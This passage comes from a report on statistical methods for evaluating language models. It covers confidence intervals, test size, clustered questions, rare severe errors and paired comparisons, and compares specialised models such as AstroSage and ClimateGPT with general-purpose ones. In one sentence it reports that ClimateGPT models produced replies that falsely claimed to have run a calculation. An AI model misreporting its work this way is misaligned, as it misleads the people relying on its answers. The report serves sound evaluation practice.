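The bootstrap also failed, although researchers often recommend it when a formula is in doubt. For a test of 50 questions, a program draws 50 results at random from the 50 observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. If the model got every question right, every draw scores 100%, so the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the draw 10,000 times per test, but more repetitions don't help when the original sample contains no wrong answers.

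Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions from simulations with true rates between 2% and 98%. Arawjo also took small random samples from the results of large benchmarks, treating each model's score on the full benchmark as its true score.

| Method | Simulated, 50 questions | Simulated, 100 questions | Real results, 50 questions | Real results, 100 questions |
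|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 87.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 87.8% | 91.4% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

With 100 questions, the usual formula was nearly correct on the real results. The simulations include more true rates close to 0% or 100%, where it does worst. Its coverage was 17% in the worst simulated case, compared with 91% for Wilson. Using the usual formula therefore makes little difference when the model is mediocre, but a model good enough for advice will score close to 100%, where the formula is least reliable.

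Miller recommends the usual formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. This advice is for tests with many questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. AstroSage-70B answered 89.0% of 3,846 astronomy questions correctly, and the usual and Wilson intervals for that score both run from about 88% to 90%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name an exact size at which the usual formula becomes safe, because it depends on the test. Wilson's formula is as good on large tests and better on small ones, so the advisory service can use it for each individual score. Much of Miller's other advice, such as comparing models question by question, also applies to small tests, but with different formulas for the intervals.

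### How many questions the test needs

In the main test, the soil model gives acceptable answers to 180 of 200 questions. The Wilson interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, so the model just meets the first pass criterion, which requires a lower end of at least 85%. With 179 acceptable answers, the lower end would be 84.5% and the model would fail, but the usual formula would give 85.3% and the model would pass. The service should therefore name the formula in its pass criteria before the test.

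The required score depends on the size of the test. The last column shows how often a model with a true rate of 90% would pass.

| Questions | Right answers needed | Score needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 96.0% | 11% |
| 100 | 92 | 92.0% | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 90.0% | 56% |
| 300 | 268 | 89.3% | 69% |
| 400 | 354 | 88.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 873 | 87.3% | over 99% |

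A good model will usually fail a 50-question test and will pass a 200-question test only slightly more than half the time. Failing a test this small is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 85%. If the service expects a rate of about 90%, it should commission 400 questions or accept that it may reject an adequate model.

The evaluator has to choose the number of test questions beforehand. If they add questions after each narrow failure and stop as soon as the model passes, a model below the standard gets several chances to pass by luck.

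### Questions that share a source

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, so that a wrong answer to one doesn't change the chance of a wrong answer to another. Experts often save time by writing several questions from the same paper. If the model is weak on the paper's subject, it may get all of them wrong.

Suppose that the service's experts had written the 200 questions from 40 papers, with five questions on each, and that the model's 20 errors were distributed like this:

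| Errors on a paper's five questions | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |

Only ten papers account for all the errors. If the errors had been independent, about 16 papers would have had at least one.

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which treats each paper as a unit. The papers here average half an error each. The evaluator squares each paper's difference from this average and adds up the squares. The 30 papers with no errors contribute 30 × 0.5² = 7.5, the paper with four errors contributes 3.5² = 12.25, and the total for all the papers is 40. The standard error is √40 / 200 = 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 if the questions were independent.

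This pattern corresponds to a within-paper correlation of about 0.3, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means the model gets all or none of a paper's questions right. At a correlation of 0.3, a model that misses 10% of questions overall has a 37% chance of missing a question if it has missed another from the same paper.

For groups of equal size *m* and correlation *r*, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision is

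*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) = 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 91.

Using 91 instead of 200 in Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 82% to 95% for a score of 90%. The model now fails, even though its score hasn't changed. The service would need 440 questions from 88 papers to match the precision of 200 independent questions.

A correlation of 0.3 between scores on questions in the same group is realistic. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. The approximate correlations can be calculated from the ratios of clustered to ordinary errors and the average group sizes.

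| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (the same mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The effect is stronger when a test repeats the same situation many times. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing games, many trials shared a prompt and a game history. Intervals that accounted for this were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent.

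Adjusting for groups is unreliable when there are few of them. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from clustered standard errors also contained the true rate too rarely on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) describes two alternatives that bootstrap groups. The cluster bootstrap draws groups at random and keeps all their questions, while the more conservative hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the questions within each group. Like the simple bootstrap, both give a zero-width interval if every answer is right, so the paper proposes adding an artificial group to the data.

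The problem is easier to avoid when choosing the questions. The service draws its questions from a log, where one farm may call repeatedly or several advisers may ask about the same news. Taking only one question from each group of related questions keeps the 200 questions close to independent.

### Rare severe errors

The second pass criterion is a severe-error rate below 1%. If the true rate is *r*, a test of *n* independent questions contains no severe errors with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

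*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the 50 pilot answers contain no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%. A model that made a severe error in one answer out of 18 could still have produced this result. The rule of three, a quick approximation, divides 3 by the number of questions and gives 6%. The 5.8% limit is a little lower than the 7% error rate that the Wilson interval allows for 50 right answers out of 50, because the service is concerned only with how high the rate might be and so puts the whole 5% risk of missing the true rate on the upper side.

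Even if the model makes no severe errors on the 200 questions in the main test, the 95% upper limit on its severe error rate is 1.5%, so the test cannot show that the rate is below 1%. Showing this with no severe errors takes at least 299 questions, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 5%. It takes 473 questions if the model makes one severe error and 628 if it makes two.

A test of 299 questions is likely to show that a model meets the limit only if its true severe-error rate is well below it. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of answering all 299 without a severe error, while a model with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The service therefore has to enlarge its test to at least 300 questions, and more if it expects occasional severe errors.

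*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its true rate of harmful replies could still be 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would give no harmful replies on that test 59% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest set the paper reviews.

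Tests of that size are possible when a program can write and grade the questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. On one template, with an evaluation size of one million, it estimates failure rates of 0.025% for a version of GPT-OSS 20B and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. To save computing time, it uses importance sampling, which oversamples the variants most likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimated rate for the oversampling. The service could test its model's fertiliser arithmetic in the same way. This wouldn't test whether the model asks for the laboratory method when it is missing, because a template supplies every detail.

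The criterion covers the full mix of questions because routine questions can lead to severe errors too. If severe errors could occur only on the high-stakes questions, which make up 20% of the log, it would be enough to test 59 of those questions and find no severe errors. That would show a rate below 5% on high-stakes questions, and therefore below 1% overall.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

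The fourth criterion compares the soil model with a general-purpose model. Suppose the general-purpose model answers the same 200 questions and gets 172 right.

| | General-purpose model right | General-purpose model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil model right | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Soil model wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The two models have the same result on 180 of the 200 questions, so the comparison depends on the other 20. The soil model alone gets 14 of these right, and the general-purpose model alone gets 6 right. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would be 0.12. This is the *p*-value of McNemar's exact test. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference significant, so the soil model's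 lead of four percentage points could easily be luck.

The exact test gives *p*-values that are somewhat too large. Arawjo recommends the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a *p*-value of 0.08 here.

An interval for the difference is more useful than a *p*-value. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds 1 to each of the two counts and 2 to the number of questions before applying the usual paired formula. With *a* = 15/202 and *b* = 7/202, the difference is *a* − *b* = 0.040 and the interval is

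*a* − *b* ± 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/202),

or −0.6 to +8.5 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about −2.4 to +10.4 points. The paired interval is narrower because both models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose the service has decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to three points. The lower end of the paired interval is −0.6, which is within that limit, so the soil model meets the fourth criterion even though the test has not shown that it is better.

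Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results because none of the other methods they tried had adequate coverage on small tests, but they did not try Bonett-Price. In Arawjo's simulations comparing the two, the lowest coverage was 92% for Bonett-Price and 89% for the Bayesian method. Bonett-Price is also much simpler to calculate, so the service has little reason to use anything else when comparing a single pair of models.

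Evaluators can estimate beforehand how many questions they need to detect a difference between two models. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Detecting a true difference of four points would take about 480 questions at the level of disagreement seen between the soil model and its rival.

### Repeated answers, topic scores and model judges

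A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and evaluators often ask several times to measure this. Miller divides the uncertainty of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the variation in the model's answers. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. In an example where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

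If the soil model answers each of its 200 questions five times, the service has 1,000 answers but still only 200 questions. Treating 900 right answers out of 1,000 as independent would put the lower end of the confidence interval at 88%, which is too high. The answers to one question form a group, like questions from one paper. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 238 independent ones, so the extra 800 answers add little precision.

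Repeated answers are still useful for understanding a model's errors. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Two advisers who compare replies may notice an inconsistent error, but an error that the model repeats every time will mislead every adviser who asks that question.

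Some evaluators reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Miller advises against this unless the model will also be used at that temperature, because lowering it can change the score and even increase the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

#### Scores for separate topics

The service will also want to know which topics the model handles badly. If the 200 questions cover eight topics equally, each topic has 25 questions. A score of 20 out of 25 on lime has a Wilson interval of 61% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether the model is weak on lime.

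With eight topics, at least one is also likely to score low by chance. If the true rate is 90% on every topic, each topic has a 10% chance of scoring 20 or lower, and there is a 56% chance that at least one will. For comparisons among many models, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens the intervals so that they all contain the true rates in 95% of tests. The same correction works for topics. For eight topics, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/8) = 99.4%, which widens the interval for lime to 53% to 93%. The service should test the model on new lime questions before restricting its use on that topic.

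#### Errors by the judge

When a model judge rather than an expert grades the answers, its mistakes add uncertainty that the Wilson interval leaves out. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's style, two equally good models will get different scores, and a larger test will make this false difference look more certain.

High agreement with experts does not remove the risk of finding a false difference. Arawjo simulated judges that marked answers on a five-point scale. On most measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong marks, the risk fell as agreement rose, but never to zero. Arawjo therefore uses a human-graded sample to correct every interval and test. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a framework with a similar purpose that assesses the judge's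 reliability and answers the main evaluation question in the same analysis.

### Hierarchical models

Differences between topics, papers and repeated answers can all affect scores on the same test. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates these effects together. It gives each group its own accuracy and treats those accuracies as draws from a shared distribution.

The main advantage of a hierarchical model is partial pooling, which moves each group's score towards the overall average, especially when the group is small. Suppose that true accuracy on the eight topics varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. Chance adds a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 25 = 0.0036 to a score from 25 questions. The topic's own score gets a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0036) = 0.41. The estimate for lime, which scored 80%, is 0.41 × 80 + 0.59 × 90 = 86%.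 A full hierarchical model also estimates the variation between topics from the data and gives an interval for each result.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They argue that Miller's methods are a good start but need too much data, and they recommend their own even for groups with fewer than 20 results. As an example, they analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and placed its overall performance midway between the two. A simple average across all questions is higher, at about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning.

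The midpoint is right only for someone who cares equally about both fields, although Luettgau and colleagues regard it as the natural answer. The advisory service should still weight each topic by its share of the log.

They also suggest that two models perform equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unreliable on small tests. The soil model's pilot interval of 76% to 94% contains its main-test interval of 85% to 93%, but only because the pilot was small. Two different models with those intervals could have true rates ten points apart. A better test of equality is whether a paired interval for the difference between the models rules out a shortfall larger than a limit fixed in advance.

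A follow-up that uses the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could lead an evaluator to see false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On tasks for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

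*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026), takes a related approach. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and applies them to 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for accuracy across similar questions, but it required extra assumptions about the data. The estimated difficulties also had little relation to the question writers' own difficulty labels. Either the questions that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels are wrong. The service could use such estimates to pick out questions whose reference answers need another check.

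Testing twenty-two models provides much more information about each question than testing the two or three that an advisory service is likely to consider. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends nonparametric methods (which assume no particular distribution) or Bayesian methods when data are sparse, and mixed models that give single best estimates only when data are plentiful. In its Bayesian analysis of several AI agent benchmarks, the data were consistent with no real difference between the language models, which the single best estimates did not show.

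A hierarchical model adds almost nothing to the Wilson interval when one language model answers 300 independent questions once each. It becomes worthwhile when the service has several models, repeated answers and unequal groups of questions, and also has a statistician who can check that the calculation worked and that the result does not depend heavily on the priors.

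## Comparing the model with its base model and with general-purpose models

In the invented main test, the soil model gave acceptable answers to 180 of 200 questions. On its own, this score does not show whether the extra training in soil science helped or whether the service could have used a better model. To find out, the service has to ask other models the same questions.

Comparing the soil model with its base model shows what the specialisation changed, but whether the soil model is worth using depends on how it compares with a current general-purpose model. A specialised model may be far better than its base model from 2024 and still far worse than a general-purpose model from 2026.

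The service should also test a general-purpose model with retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages in the field's documents that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. If a general-purpose model with the state guide does as well as the soil model, the service has little need for a model trained on soil science.

Base models often come in two versions. Meta, for example, publishes each Llama model in a raw version, which AstroSage's developers started from, and a conversational version labelled "Instruct". A specialised model may outperform the raw version just because it has been trained to answer questions, so comparing it with the conversational version is usually fairer.

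### Specialised models and their base models

SciFactCheck, a benchmark by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, pairs seven specialised models with the general-purpose models they are based on. It covers 500 concepts in each of five fields. The concepts come from review papers with more than 100 citations, except in the arts and humanities, where they come from an encyclopedia of philosophy. Each model wrote about each concept from memory, then listed references.

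When claims were checked against the review paper or encyclopedia article, the median OpenFActScore was 0.632 for the specialised models and 0.667 for the general-purpose ones. The citation score is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of listed works that exist and the number of existing works divided by a target of five, with the second capped at 1. If a model lists four works and two exist, the fractions are 2/4 and 2/5, and the score is 0.44.

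The average scores for each pair show how much the models vary.

| Specialised model | Base model | Supported claims, base → specialised | Citation score, base → specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| S1-Base 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
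| S1-Base 32B | Qwen3 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| SciTulu 7B | Tulu 2 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| SciTulu 70B | Tulu 2 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Five of the seven specialised models had fewer supported claims than their base models, and the two SciTulu models stayed about level. This is weak evidence that the five became less truthful, because OpenFActScore's ratings barely agreed with those of human annotators. It may also favour a certain style, such as broad statements that almost any review would support, and this could bias the comparison, whereas random errors would only blur the differences between models. It also gives lower scores to very short replies, and the SciLitLLM models wrote shorter paragraphs than their base models. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since both S1-Base models wrote slightly more than their base models and still scored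 lower.

The fall in citation scores is better evidence, because it occurred in all seven pairs and the program that checked the citations was right about 90% of the time. Some of the fall came from models citing less, which is a smaller fault than inventing papers. S1-Base 32B gave no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 concepts, compared with three for its base model. If it had matched its base model on all the other concepts, it would have scored about 0.33. It scored 0.231, so most of the drop came from the references it did give.

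The team ran VeriScore, which checks claims against web pages, on only three of the pairs. OpenScholar scored higher than its base model (0.629 to 0.604), SciTulu 70B scored about the same as its base model, and SciLitLLM 7B scored lower than its base model. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think OpenScholar probably gained from retrieval, which its developers designed it to use. However, the prompts supplied no outside text, so the gain may have come from OpenScholar's training instead.

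### Specialised models and general-purpose models

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared four science models with three general-purpose ones. GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions and reference answers from review articles in chemistry, computer science, biology and physics, then graded the models' answers. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1, depending on the field, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.78 to 0.81, and Llama 4 Scout 0.60 to 0.64. The best science model, FORGE-L, averaged 0.47 to 0.49, and the other three averaged between 0.25 and 0.40.

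None of the four science models was tested against its own base model, and most were older or much smaller than the models they were compared with. The results therefore show that these four models were poor choices in 2025, but not that scientific training had harmed them.

The multiple-choice part of the same study shows that a comparison can mislead when the prompt contains no worked examples. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 4 Scout scored 31% when it saw only the question and 97% when the prompt included two worked examples. It could evidently answer the questions but did not give its answers in the expected form. Without examples, the much smaller SciGLM-6B would have appeared nearly three times as accurate (87%).

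A similar problem affects the materials-science results in *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote its 1,757 questions from research papers, each in two versions, one that needs a long explanation and one that needs a yes or no. GPT-4o judged the long answers.

| Model | Long answers accepted | Yes-or-no questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | about 85% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 3 | 61% | 53% |
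| Honeybee (materials science) | 20% | 9% |
| Llasmol (chemistry) | 5% | 28% |
| Mol-Instructions (molecules) | 0.2% | 23% |

A model that answered "yes" to everything would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. The specialised models scored far below that, so they must often have failed to answer yes or no. Llasmol frequently replied with a chemical name inside the formatting tags from its training data. Cheung and colleagues blame this on overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles other tasks badly, and on the difference between those examples and the test. Llasmol and Mol-Instructions learned tasks about molecules and reactions, so a test of general materials science is weak evidence of how well they do the work they were made for. But an adviser who types ordinary questions can't use a model that fails to follow them, even if it has the relevant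 knowledge.

The two ClimateGPT models scored lowest on the 436 atmospheric problems of Ran and colleagues. The 70-billion-weight version solved 3.1% when it had to write code and 4.1% when it answered in prose, while the 13-billion version solved 0.8% and 3.7%. Qwen-3.5-9B, a smaller general-purpose model, solved 63.4% in code with its reasoning switched off. Ran and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to weak base models and partly to poor programming. Programming can explain only a little, since both models still failed about 96% of the problems when they could answer in prose. The team did not test ClimateGPT's base models, so the results don't show whether the climate training helped or hurt. The ClimateGPT models also produced eight of the ten confirmed replies that falsely reported running a calculation.

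### How the comparator decides the result in astronomy

Lama and colleagues compared the astronomy models with both their base models and general-purpose models on the same 204 open-ended problems. They report that AstroSage-8B scored 0.083 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, and that AstroSage-70B scored 0.074 higher than the conversational Llama 3.1 70B. Comparisons with other models in the study give a different impression. The intervals below are rough calculations from the average marks.

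| Astronomy model | Compared with | Difference in average mark | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.083 | +0.04 to +0.13 |
| AstroSage-8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | −0.020 | −0.08 to +0.04 |
| AstroSage-70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | +0.074 | −0.01 to +0.16 |
| AstroSage-70B | GPT-OSS 20B | +0.005 | −0.09 to +0.10 |
| AstroSage-70B | GPT-OSS 120B | −0.321 | −0.41 to −0.23 |

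AstroSage-8B clearly outscored what was probably the raw Llama 3.1 8B, but that model also scored lower than a conversational Llama with only 1 billion weights. AstroSage-8B showed no gain over Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older conversational model of the same size.

AstroSage-70B's gain is more believable because the model it was compared with could hold a conversation, but the interval for the gain includes zero. The intervals are unpaired, so a paired comparison might still show that the gain is real. The gap between AstroSage-70B and GPT-OSS 120B is too large for pairing to matter.

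The settings may also have affected the results. Lama and colleagues asked every model for a concise answer with only essential reasoning, ran GPT-OSS 120B at low reasoning effort and gave GPT-5.5 no extra reasoning. On the atmospheric problems, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score from 90.8% to 97.6%, so the general-purpose models may have been able to score higher. AstroSage-70B reasons at length only when its system prompt includes an instruction to do so. An evaluator should run each model at the settings that users will have, and record those settings.

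The gains on multiple-choice questions are much more certain. De Haan and colleagues found that AstroSage-8B scored 6.2 points higher than its base model, and AstroSage-70B scored 6.5 points higher than its base model. With 3,846 questions, even an unpaired confidence interval for the larger model's gain runs from about 5 to 8 points. That gain reduced the error rate by more than a third, from 17.5% to 11.0%. Earlier astronomy models, the AstroLLaMA series, had often done worse than their base models, partly because their developers fine-tuned them on too little material.

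AstroSage's training therefore improved its recall of astronomy, at least when it was given answer options, but the evidence that it also improved calculation is weak. De Haan and colleagues themselves expect general-purpose models to keep an advantage in complex mathematics. There is also slight evidence that users may like AstroSage's written answers. In de Haan and colleagues' blind comparison on 15 cosmology questions, three raters preferred AstroSage-8B to the conversational Llama 3.1 8B in 73% of cases. However, the raters judged quality, and people can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong. The sample of 15 questions is also very small, regardless of the number of raters.

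### Giving a general-purpose model the documents

Cheung and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving each model the five paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, drawn from the papers the questions were based on. On long answers, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 51% to 87%, slightly above Grok-3 without documents. Phi-4-mini, another small general-purpose model, gained only five points. Honeybee fell from 20% to 3%, and the two chemistry models stayed below 7%. Retrieval therefore helps only if the model can read and use the passages, an ability that narrow training may weaken.

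Qwen's gain is close to a best case, because the collection always contained the passage that answered the question. A researcher who asks about an unsettled problem may find no such passage. The advisers are in a better position, since the state guide answers many of their questions directly.

In the hypothetical main test, the soil model could consult the guide, but the general-purpose model that answered 172 questions correctly could not. Suppose the service now runs all three models on the same 200 questions, both with and without the guide.

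| Model | Right without the guide | Right with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 104 (52%) | 168 (84%) |
| Soil model | 126 (63%) | 180 (90%) |
| General-purpose model | 172 (86%) | 186 (93%) |

Specialised training adds 11 points without the guide and 6 with it. The guide adds 32 points to the base model, far more than the training does. The soil model with the guide scores 4 points higher than the general-purpose model without it, but 3 points lower when both can use the guide.

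Suppose that, when both models have the guide, the soil model alone is right on 7 questions and the general-purpose model alone on 13. The paired interval for the difference then runs from −7.5 to +1.6 points. The service had decided to accept a shortfall of at most three points, so the soil model no longer meets the fourth criterion, which it met against the unaided general-purpose model. The pass criteria should therefore list the documents and tools the comparison model may use.

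### Why further training can make answers worse

Catastrophic forgetting happens when new training overwrites what a model already knew. It is easiest to see on tests outside the model's field. AstroSage-8B scored below the conversational Llama 3.1 8B on five of six general benchmarks before it was merged with that model. Merging recovered most of the loss, although AstroSage-8B remained worse at following instructions.

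The SciFactCheck pairs fit this explanation to some extent. The four SciLitLLM and S1-Base models went through continued pretraining on large scientific collections and then fine-tuning, and all four did worse than their base models on supported claims. SciTulu and OpenScholar had only fine-tuning and did only slightly worse than their base models, or no worse. But the developers also used different base models and data, and SciLitLLM's training included billions of tokens of general web text, which should have limited the forgetting.

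Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model may also do harm by teaching it to state an answer whether or not it has the knowledge. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in support. Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new knowledge increases invention, and Gekhman and colleagues found that it does little to help a model acquire that knowledge. AstroSage-8B's failure to learn its papers' first authors is consistent with the second finding. The multiple-choice gains show that a model can still learn a field from enough text, probably during continued pretraining, where the same fact appears in many forms.

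The model may also copy the usually firm tone of scientific papers without learning the evidence behind their findings. SciFactCheck's specialised models did use slightly more certain language overall. A simpler possibility is that the training texts contain errors and outdated claims, such as Iowa's old phosphorus classes.

No study here separates these causes. Doing so would require training several copies of one base model on the same texts, varying the method or amount of training. The advisory service can reject the model without knowing the cause, but the model's developers need to know it to repair the damage. They could start with the questions that the base model answered correctly and the soil model got wrong. If these mostly concern arithmetic or following instructions, adding general training material may help. If they concern fertiliser rates, the soil texts need checking.

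### Old base models and new competitors

Defenders of specialisation can object that these studies compare older specialised models with newer general-purpose ones. Lama and colleagues note that the astronomy models they tested were built on Llama models, not on the strongest general-purpose models of the day, so their comparison does not fairly test specialisation as a method. The same objection applies to *SciTrust 2.0* and ClimateGPT. It is weaker against SciFactCheck, which compared each specialised model with its own base model and found that most of the specialised models still did worse.

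Specialising a stronger base model might give a better result. If GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 0.654, gained the same 0.074 as AstroSage-70B, it would score 0.728, higher than any model in the study. But the gain might not carry over, because a stronger model may already have learned most of what the astronomy papers contain, and it has more to lose during further training. Lama and colleagues plan to test this with newer base models.

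An institution choosing a model today has to judge the model on offer, so the defence makes no difference to its choice. The comparison also becomes less favourable to the specialised model as general-purpose models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general-purpose models in the astronomy study, are older than the strongest public models of December 2026. The service therefore has to rerun this comparison with a current general-purpose model before it decides, and again whenever a much better one appears. It needs to compare the soil model with its base model only once, as long as the weights of both models and the questions stay the same.

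### When to choose the less accurate model

An institution may have good reason to accept a lower score, for example if its data must stay on its own computers. The right comparison is then with the best general-purpose model that it can download and run on the same hardware. In astronomy, an institution that could run GPT-OSS 120B would have no reason to prefer AstroSage-70B for this kind of problem. For one that could run only a much smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B did about as well as AstroSage-70B.

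Cost can be the deciding factor in choosing a model when the job is large and the required accuracy is modest. De Haan and colleagues estimate that processing the astrophysics section of arXiv would cost ten times as much with Gemini 3.0 Flash as with AstroSage-70B. Gemini scored 1.3 points higher on their multiple-choice test. For sorting or summarising a quarter of a million papers, the saving from using AstroSage-70B may well justify a few more errors. Such a saving matters much less for 1,000 adviser questions a week, where one wrong fertiliser rate can cost a farmer $4,000.

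A specialised model may also be better at the most important part of the work, even if its average score is lower. The soil model might answer fewer questions correctly than the general-purpose model but make fewer severe errors because it asks for the missing laboratory method more often. The service can find this out only by comparing severe errors separately, on enough questions to detect a difference.

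These reasons can justify using a model when a better one exists, but the model must still meet the criteria for acceptable answers, severe errors and confident errors. If privacy rules out hosted models, the service should specify a downloadable competitor in the fourth criterion before the test.

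## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

The invented service's third pass criterion is that fewer than 5% of high-confidence answers are wrong. Applying it requires a confidence value for every answer in the test. There are several ways to get one, and they can give very different values for the same answer.

### Five sources of a confidence value

A language model computes a probability for each token it could write next. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can record these probabilities, but many providers of hosted models do not reveal them. If the answer is a single letter, the evaluator can divide that letter's probability by the total for all the options to get a confidence score. Long answers are harder to score because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with length. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 99% each have a joint probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%,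 so evaluators often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The average still depends on wording as well as content. A model that is equally likely to write "67 pounds" and "67 lb" splits the probability between them, although they mean the same thing.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler and works with any model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also tried a verbal scale in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. The model chose one of seven ratings from "very low" to "very high", and the team converted these to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

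The evaluator can also ask for a verdict. In the version that Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) describe in *Know When You're Wrong*, the model writes its answer and then has to say, with only "Yes" or "No", whether the answer is correct. The evaluator ignores which word the model would choose and reads the probabilities of both:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 90%.

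An evaluator can estimate confidence from agreement among repeated answers, without access to the model's probabilities. The evaluator asks the same question ten times in separate conversations, and a program or a second model groups the answers by meaning. If seven answers recommend 67 pounds of phosphate, two recommend 85 and one recommends none, the confidence in 67 pounds is 70%. As in answer matching, the grouping must account for units. The method takes about ten times as much computation as asking once.

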